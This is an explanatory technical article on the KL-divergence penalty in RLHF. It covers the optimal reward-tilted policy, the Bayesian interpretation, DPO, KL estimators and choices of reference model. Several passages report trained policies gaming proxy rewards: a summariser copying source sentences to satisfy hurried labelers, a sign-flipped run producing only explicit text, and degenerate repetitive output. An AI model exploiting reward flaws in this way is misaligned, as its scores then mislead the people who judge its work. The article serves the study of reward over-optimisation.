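# The KL penalty in RLHF: what keeping a model close to its pretrained distribution protects, and what it does not guarantee

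## Reward training and the measure of distance between two models

The KL penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. During training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The penalty grows as the model's answers drift from those of a fixed earlier model, called the reference model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 as a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers hope the penalty will preserve what the model learned from ordinary text and stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

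### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a sequence is the probability of the whole sequence. If the first part of the text is a fixed prompt $x$, the model is therefore a probability distribution over answers $y$:

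$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, so researchers call the model being trained, viewed as this distribution, the policy. The KL penalty compares two such distributions, so it depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to outputs, and not directly on their weights or internal computations.

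In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model, called the pretrained model or base model, continues text more readily than it answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with fragments of web pages, including a line about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training after pretraining, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

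The further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Next comes a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built theirs at OpenAI by showing people four answers to the same prompt and asking for the best one. They took a copy of the language model, gave it a new final layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$, and trained it so that the expression

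$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

came out high for the answer $y_b$ that people had picked. The score is a proxy reward. What the designers want is the true utility of an answer, and the score tracks that at best on answers similar to the ones people compared.

In the reinforcement learning step of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the policy samples an answer, the reward model gives the whole answer one score, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million sampled answers with a reward model built from at most 60,000 human judgements, so the model scored more than thirty answers for every human judgement. If the reward model misjudges some kinds of answer, the policy has many chances to find them during training this long.

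Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the training loop but replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the final number in a mathematics answer is correct, or whether the model's code passes a test suite. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, judges such rewards much less prone to exploitation than reward models, and reports that many RLVR recipes drop the KL penalty. A test suite can still miss a fault, so the score remains a proxy, though usually a more accurate one.

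### Divergence in nats

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under $P$ and its probability under the other distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.72, in probability. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

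For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, while the trained policy gives each answer half the time. The log-ratio of policy to reference is ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.91 for B and ln(0.5/0.99) = −0.68 for A. The divergence of the policy from the reference is the average log-ratio under the policy, which is 0.5 × 3.91 − 0.5 × 0.68, or about 1.61 nats.

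In training, the penalty enters as a correction to the reward of each sampled answer. Ziegler and colleagues used

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of a nat in units of reward. With $\beta$ = 0.1, answer B in the example loses 0.39 of its reward and answer A gains 0.07. The correction for a single answer can thus be a bonus, but its average over the policy's answers is always a cost, equal to $\beta$ times the divergence. To give the price a meaning, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model so that its scores on the reference model's answers had a variance of 1. When they set $\beta$ to 0.1 for summaries of news articles, a nat therefore cost a tenth of a standard deviation of the reward.

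The divergence depends heavily on the order of the two distributions. The table gives it in both directions for the example above and for two extreme versions of that example.

| Reference (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | KL(policy, reference) | KL(reference, policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |
| 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% | infinite | 0.69 nats |
| 99%, 1% | 100%, 0% | 0.01 nats | infinite |

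KL(policy, reference), the reverse KL, averages over the policy's own answers. It becomes infinite if the policy can produce an answer to which the reference assigns zero probability, because the ratio inside the KL then has a zero denominator. Neural language models normally give every token some probability, so in practice the value is large but finite. KL(reference, policy), the forward KL, averages over the reference's answers and becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to an answer the reference can produce. KL is not a true distance, though researchers often call it "KL distance", because its value can change when the two models are swapped.

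The usual penalty is the reverse KL, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes as the traditional choice. It is practical because it needs only the answers that reinforcement learning already samples from the policy. It penalises new behaviour heavily if that behaviour was improbable under the reference, but it barely penalises the loss of an uncommon old behaviour. For example, entirely dropping an answer that the reference gave 1% of the time adds only a hundredth of a nat to the KL, as the last row of the table shows.

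A forward penalty would reverse these effects. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives both versions of the objective. The forward version splits into a reward term and a term that trains the policy to imitate the reference's answers. Lambert shows that minimising the supervised fine-tuning loss is likewise equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the example answers to the model, with the examples in place of the reference.

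For answers of many tokens, the divergence is a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the full proof, which is short. The probability of an answer is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum over tokens. The term for position $t$ does not depend on anything after $t$, so averaging over later tokens leaves it unchanged. Its expected value is therefore the divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position, averaged over the openings that the policy itself writes.

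A KL figure means little without the length of the answer. In one task, where the policy wrote 24 tokens, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats, which is about 0.42 nats per token. Each token the policy wrote was typically about 1.5 times more probable under the policy than under the reference. These factors multiply, so a typical 24-token continuation was some 22,000 times more probable under the policy. In a 1,000-token answer, the same 10 nats would allow only 0.01 nats per token. Developers who treat the total as an allowance call it a KL budget.

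The sum over whole answers has too many terms to compute exactly. With the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, there are more than $10^{112}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens. The training code samples answers from the policy, computes each answer's log-probability under both models, and averages the differences. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and *A Comedy of Estimators* compares it with another unbiased estimator that developers commonly use instead.

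### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than large language models. KL control is a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward while paying for every deviation from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that write sequences. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, and its melodies were dull: 63% of the notes belonged to some excessively repeated stretch. They then turned rules from a textbook on composition into a reward, kept a frozen copy of the network as the prior policy, and trained a second copy to maximise

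$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{c} - \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}, \text{prior})$$

Multiplying through by $c$ shows that this constant is what later work calls $\beta$.

Excessive repetition fell to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained only on the music rules followed them but lost the patterns of the original songs. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen copy, about what random choice among the 38 available actions would give. All three variants that used the frozen copy in training stayed closer to the original data, even after three million steps.

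Jaques and colleagues had the same two aims as later work. They wanted to retain what the network had learned from data, and to guard against flawed rewards, since they wrote that designers often cannot fully trust a hand-made reward. Their second experiment, on strings that encode drug-like molecules, supports that distrust. They noticed that a model could exploit the reward by writing long carbon chains, and added explicit penalties against it. The final model still leaned towards simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues attributed this partly to the prior, under which carbon was highly probable. A penalty for leaving the prior does little to block a shortcut that both the reward and the prior favour.

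Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and replaced the handwritten rules with a reward model. They wrote that the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In two tasks, the policy continued passages from novels in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The labelers judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference model for these tasks was GPT-2 after extra training on books.

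Without a penalty to keep it near the reference model, a policy trained to maximise a sentiment classifier's score continued a love scene with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Looser constraints brought higher reward and less natural text. Because runs with the same $\beta$ could finish at quite different divergences, the researchers sometimes set a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% per step until the policy settled near it. The targets were 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for description.

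During the project, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have led to incoherent text, but the error also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed near natural language while it pursued the lowest human ratings. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The pull towards natural language had worked as intended and kept the output readable, but it did not improve its content.

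Later authors often treat the two hopes as settled. According to *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), constraining the divergence "prevents reward over-optimization and ensures that the model retains fluency". Over-optimisation here means that proxy reward rises while true utility falls. The 2019 results are good evidence that the constraint preserves fluency, at least in short passages. But fluency is only a fraction of what pretraining teaches, and the gibberish samples do not show whether a policy near the reference model also keeps that model's knowledge and skills.

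The case that the penalty limits over-optimisation rests on the reward model's training data. A reward model trained on comparisons of the reference's answers should be most accurate on similar answers, so a policy that stays close should receive reliable scores. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues also collected fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers during training, and found that this mattered. The argument also assumes that the reward's errors occur on answers unlike the reference's, and the summarisation results give a reason to doubt this. Even with the penalty and fresh comparisons, the policy learned to copy whole sentences, doing so in 98% of cases for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time, and the researchers suspected that many labelers were just checking whether a sentence appeared in the source. GPT-2 had sometimes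 copied before any reward training, so the policy could produce what the labelers would reward without doing anything unusual for the reference.

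## The penalised objective and the policy that maximises it

What the penalty charges for a habit such as copying follows from the objective. For each prompt $x$, developers train the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers, and the second is the penalty. For a given reward, reference model and positive $\beta$, exactly one policy maximises $J$, and it has a simple formula.

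### A cost on every token

Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, the training program can charge the penalty one token at a time. The reward model's single score arrives with the last token. The token at position $t$ therefore earns

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

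Suppose an answer has three tokens with log-ratios 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, the reward model gives the answer a score of 2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the score added at the last token, the per-token rewards are −0.05, 0.02 and 1.90. They sum to 1.87, which equals the score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole answer, 1.3.

Reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards from its own position onwards. Ziegler and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so later rewards count in full. The training signal for an early token therefore includes the KL penalties on all the tokens after it. An ordinary first word is penalised if it leads into a passage that the reference model would hardly ever write.

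### The reward-tilted reference

Lambert derives the best policy by first dividing the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the two terms combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

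This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. Its values over all answers add up to $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ instead of 1, so the next step is to divide by that sum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In terms of this distribution the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

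The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so $J$ is highest there. This optimum is the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the result renormalised. We call it the reward-tilted reference.

The table works this out for a prompt with three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
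|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| KL(policy, reference) | 0 | | 0.68 nats | 2.37 nats |

At $\beta$ = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, and dividing by their total, 2.38, gives the fourth column. A policy that always gave answer C would get the full reward of 3, but its KL divergence from the reference would be 3.00 nats, so $J$ would be almost zero. $J$ is 0.40 for the reference policy and 0.87 for the optimal one.

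Answer B gains a little probability at $\beta$ = 1 and loses most of its probability at $\beta$ = 0.5, although its reward is the same. Under the formula for the optimum, an answer becomes more probable only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which is 0.87 at $\beta$ = 1 and 1.56 at $\beta$ = 0.5. At the optimum, every answer has the same reward after the penalty, $\beta \log Z$, so moving probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective.

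An answer with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability at the optimum, because no finite multiplier changes a zero. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, so in practice the size of the multiplier determines how far an unlikely answer's probability can rise. With $\beta$ = 0.1, a reward advantage of about 1.4 over another answer multiplies an answer's relative probability by about a million.

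A trained policy may fall short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap with a 124-million-parameter model and a sentiment classifier as the reward. They estimated the optimum's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After two million training samples, their policy earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate was impractical at larger divergences, where continuations that are likely under the optimal policy are too rare among the reference model's samples.

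### The reference as a prior

The reward-tilted reference has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and renormalises to give a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They assume the reward is never positive, so $\exp(r)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

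For instance, suppose the reference produces text A 60% of the time and text B 40% of the time. A is inoffensive with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. At $\beta$ = 1, the posterior probability of A is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 93%. At $\beta$ = 0.5, the likelihoods are squared, as if two independent judges had each found the text inoffensive, and the posterior rises to 99%. In this reading, $1/\beta$ is the number of times the evidence is applied. A large penalty gives a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it, while a very small one amounts to taking the reward as close to absolute truth.

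Training then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the member closest to it in KL divergence. The family here is the set of distributions the network can represent, and it need not contain the exact posterior. The proof for any $\beta$ in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference.

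Without the penalty, there is no prior and the objective is just the average reward, which is highest when the policy gives only the highest-reward answers. In the three-answer example, the best policy would give C every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking and poor exploration. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had tried every possible text, because variety does not in itself raise the objective. They connect it to the loss of fluency and diversity that researchers had seen in translation, summarisation and code generation. They argue that a full distribution is useful even to a translator who needs only one translation, because it also shows how uncertain the model is, and because a language model's most probable output is often poor.

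Even a tiny penalty changes the optimum when many answers tie for the highest score. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal at $\beta$ = 0, including one that repeats a single solution. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which keep their original proportions. If the reference is right 20% of the time, the KL divergence of that policy from the reference is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats.

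Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for this training. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, while methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as RLHF. They therefore credit the divergence with the success of RLHF. They concede that their account gives little guidance for choosing $\beta$ and does not explain why reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

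The Bayesian reading explains how the penalty can preserve fluency and variety, since the prior supplies both, but it does not show that the reward is accurate. If the reward model overrates a kind of answer, the posterior is a correct update on mistaken evidence, and a policy that approximates the posterior more closely also reproduces the error more closely.

### Direct preference optimisation

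The formula for the optimum can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A policy's log-ratios to the reference therefore determine the reward for which it would be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train a policy on pairs of answers that people have compared, without a separate reward model.

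The expression that Ziegler and colleagues used for four answers reduces, for two, to $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, the modelled probability that a person prefers the winning answer $y_w$ to the losing answer $y_l$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the rewards matters, and both answers share a prompt, so the unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. With the policy in training substituted for $\pi^*$, the negative logarithm of this probability is the DPO loss, which Lambert gives as

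$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO needs no samples from the policy and no estimate of the divergence, because the penalty is built into the assumed form of the optimum. This simplifies training but weakens the constraint. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. It is the same when those log-ratios are +5 and −5 as when they are −1 and −11, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable. Lambert describes a variant with an extra term that rewards the policy for giving the preferred answer a high absolute probability.

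If everyone who compares two answers picks the same one, the DPO loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the answers' implicit rewards becomes. A perfect fit would drive the losing answer's probability to zero whatever the value of $\beta$. The gap between a reward model's scores also tends to grow without limit during training, but once developers freeze the model, its scores are finite and so is the KL divergence at the optimum.

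### Choosing the price or the distance

In reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty, developers can fix $\beta$ and accept whatever divergence results, or fix a divergence and let $\beta$ adjust. For the second approach, Ziegler and colleagues updated the coefficient at each step by the rule

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

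The clip function limits the error to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 11, the error is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 15 nats, the error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 steps, so the policy can overshoot the target for a while before the controller brings it back.

The controller also lowers $\beta$ when the divergence is below the target, until the policy moves further from the reference. Unlike a simple upper limit, it therefore pushes the policy to the target divergence even if a smaller one would have been enough for the task.

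The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward changes the optimal policy in the same way as halving $\beta$. With a normalised reward model, Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts, less than a third of their value for news articles. Values for checkable tasks can be much smaller. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, report runs at 0.001 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, where the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the correct one. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, a policy 100 nats from the reference incurs a penalty of 0.1 at this $\beta$, which a ten-percentage-point gain in accuracy would offset. At $\beta$ = 0.1, a policy only one nat from the reference would incur the same penalty.

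*A Comedy of Estimators* compares penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 on mathematics, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the stable runs, smaller coefficients gave higher accuracy. On a code-reasoning task, training with no penalty did best.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discusses several ways to estimate the divergence from sampled answers. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) writes out three of them under their usual names. For an output $y$ sampled from the policy, with $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

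$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

The first estimator is the plain log-ratio, which is correct on average but so noisy that an average over a few samples can be negative. The second is never negative, and its average is close to the divergence when the two models are similar. The third has the correct average because $\rho$ averages 1 over the policy's samples, so adding $\rho - 1$ doesn't change the average. It is also never negative, since $\log \rho$ never exceeds $\rho - 1$.

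The differences appear in the example from the first section, where the reference answers A 99% of the time and the policy answers A and B equally often.

| Estimator | Value if the sample is A | Value if the sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.68 | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| $k_2$ | 0.23 | 7.65 | 3.94 |
| $k_3$ | 0.30 | 2.93 | 1.61 |

The true divergence is 1.61 nats. The values of $k_3$ vary less than those of $k_1$, and $k_2$ averages more than twice the true value. $k_2$ is much more accurate when the two models nearly agree. If the reference gives each of two answers half the time and the policy gives them 55% and 45% of the time, $k_2$ averages 0.00500 nats against a true value of 0.00501. Tang and Munos measured the errors on random distributions over 100 outcomes. With few samples, both $k_2$ and $k_3$ were more accurate than $k_1$, but with many samples $k_2$ was the least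 accurate because of its bias.

Another way to reduce the noise is to replace part of the sampling with an exact average. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator in *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* does this by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position, but it still has to sample the answers.

### Accurate estimates with the wrong gradient

To change the policy, the training program needs the gradient of the divergence, which is the rate at which it changes with each of the model's parameters. An estimator $k$ whose average is the divergence satisfies

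$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla k\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[k\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Changing the parameters changes the estimate for each answer, which gives the first term, and how often each answer comes up, which gives the second. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or add it to the loss, the quantity the software differentiates and reduces. If the estimate is in the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number and computes only the second term. If it is in the loss, the software treats the sampled answers as fixed and computes only the first term.

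Tang and Munos and *A Comedy of Estimators* work out the consequences. The table gives the average gradient for a single token.

| Estimator | Placed in the reward | Placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | gradient of KL(policy, reference) | zero |
| $k_2$ | gradient of neither divergence | gradient of KL(policy, reference) |
| $k_3$ | gradient of KL(policy, reference) − KL(reference, policy) | gradient of KL(reference, policy) |

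Putting $k_1$ in the loss does not penalise the policy on average, because its gradient is $\nabla \log \pi$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples since probabilities add up to 1. $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the reverse KL, but it has the correct gradient when used in the loss. $k_3$ estimates the reverse KL correctly, but using it in the loss moves the policy down the gradient of the forward KL instead. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. They multiply the added term $\rho - 1$ by an arbitrary number $\lambda$, which leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but multiplies the pull towards the reference by $\lambda$.

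The configuration matters because group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt, made $k_3$ in the loss popular. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), $k_3$ was chosen because its value has lower variance and is never negative.

Tang and Munos also give the optimum for the forward penalty, $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda^* - r(y))$, where $\lambda^*$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three-answer example at $\beta$ = 1, this gives 0.23, 0.12 and 0.65, whereas the reverse penalty gives 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The forward optimum is 1.33 nats from the reference by the usual measure, about twice as far as the reverse optimum. At $\beta$ = 0.5 the forward penalty gives 0.12, 0.06 and 0.82, which is closer to the reference than the reverse optimum at the same $\beta$.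 A published value of $\beta$ therefore does not determine the intended policy unless the developers also state which estimator they used and where they put it.

The gradient of the forward KL is also much less sensitive to how unusual a behaviour was for the reference. Suppose a policy gives answer B half the time, and each gradient is measured per unit of change in the log-odds of B. If the reference gave B once in a hundred answers, the gradient is 1.15 for the reverse KL and 0.49 for the forward. If the reference gave it once in a million, the reverse gradient triples to 3.45, while the forward gradient rises only to 0.50. The forward KL therefore largely removes the heavy penalty on behaviour that was improbable under the reference, and that penalty is a main reason for using the reverse KL.

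How much this matters in practice depends on how far apart the models are. In the mathematics runs by Tang and Munos, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar reward at each level of divergence. They suggest this was because the policies were still so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. With these more distant models, the correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while $k_3$ in the loss made little progress.

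In that experiment, gradients for whole answers did even better. A loss that adds up separate penalties for each token leaves out the effect of early tokens on later divergences, even if the gradient at each position is correct. A penalty in the reward includes this effect, because each token's credit includes the penalties that follow.

The training runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* are consistent with this. With $k_1$ in the loss, several runs became unstable, probably because a gradient that averages zero still adds noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$. The table suggests that this happened because the two divergences almost cancel near the reference, leaving hardly any penalty, and because the subtracted term pushes the policy further from the reference where it has stopped giving answers that the reference gives.

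Only $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss trained stably, and $k_1$ in the reward gave higher accuracy. At $\beta$ = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. These gains do not show that the correct gradient kept the policy closer to the reference. The researchers plotted the KL in only the forward direction, and by that measure the policy trained with $k_3$ in the loss stayed closer. They could not explain the difference in accuracy.

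In large training runs, the answers often come from a slightly older copy of the policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying $k_3$ by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older copy. *EMA Policy Gradient* proves that this also repairs the gradient when the two copies are identical. The ratio then equals 1 and does not change the value of $k_3$, but it still varies with the parameters, which supplies the missing term in the gradient. Another repair keeps the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a method in the training library verl does this. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) drops $k_3$ altogether for models that do not write token by token. It compares whole answers, where a log-ratio of 10 would make $\rho$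 about 22,000, and reports stable learning on Sudoku puzzles with $k_2$.

The correction used for DeepSeek-V3.2 matters most for tokens that are far less likely under the policy than under the reference. If the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the current policy gives it 0.01%, $\rho$ is 1,000. In the rare samples that contain this token, plain $k_3$ in the loss pushes its probability up with a weight of 999. With the correction, the large terms cancel and the weight is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9.

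## Which model serves as the reference, and who still uses the penalty

Two developers who publish the same β for the same estimator may still be restraining different things, because they may measure distance from different models. Training can penalise distance from the pretrained model or from its supervised fine-tuned version, both of which stay fixed for the whole run. It can also limit how far the policy moves from the copy that sampled the latest batch of answers. Developers can also reset the reference by periodically replacing it with the current policy. People describe all four as keeping the model close, but only a fixed reference penalises the policy's total drift over the run.

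### Fixed references

In RLHF, the reference is often the SFT model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Reinforcement learning usually starts from that model, so the penalty starts at zero. If the reward model was trained on people's comparisons of the SFT model's answers, it should also be most reliable on answers like those. The pretrained model may respond to a question with fragments of web pages, a behavior developers don't want to preserve.

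When the supervised fine-tuned model is the reference, the penalty also discourages the policy from undoing any damage that fine-tuning did. Suppose the pretrained model gave some useful answer 5% of the time and fine-tuning cut this to 0.01%. If the policy returns to 5%, the log-ratio is ln 500, or about 6.2, each time it gives that answer. With β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.62 from the reward, although the policy has only recovered something the pretrained model could do.

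If the pretrained model were the reference, the penalty would not discourage that recovery, but it would discourage the habits that fine-tuning taught on purpose. If fine-tuning raised the share of direct answers from 2% to 90%, each direct answer would start with a log-ratio of ln 45, or 3.8, before reinforcement learning had changed anything. The pretrained model is a more natural reference when developers skip supervised fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning to it directly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this setup. If β = 0, the pretrained model is only the starting point, and nothing in the objective favours staying near it.

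The model can still drift further from either fixed reference as long as the extra reward exceeds the extra penalty. The penalty also covers only responses to the training prompts, so changes in the model's responses to other prompts don't increase it.

### Limits on each update

PPO samples a batch of answers and then makes several updates to the policy with that batch. The algorithm gives each token an advantage $A$, which is positive if the answer did better than expected. It then maximises the average of

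$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the batch. Once a favoured token's ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, raising it further brings no gain, so its gradient is zero. The reason for the limit is that the advantages come from the old policy's answers and become a worse guide as the new policy moves away. Researchers call the region in which they still rely on them a trust region.

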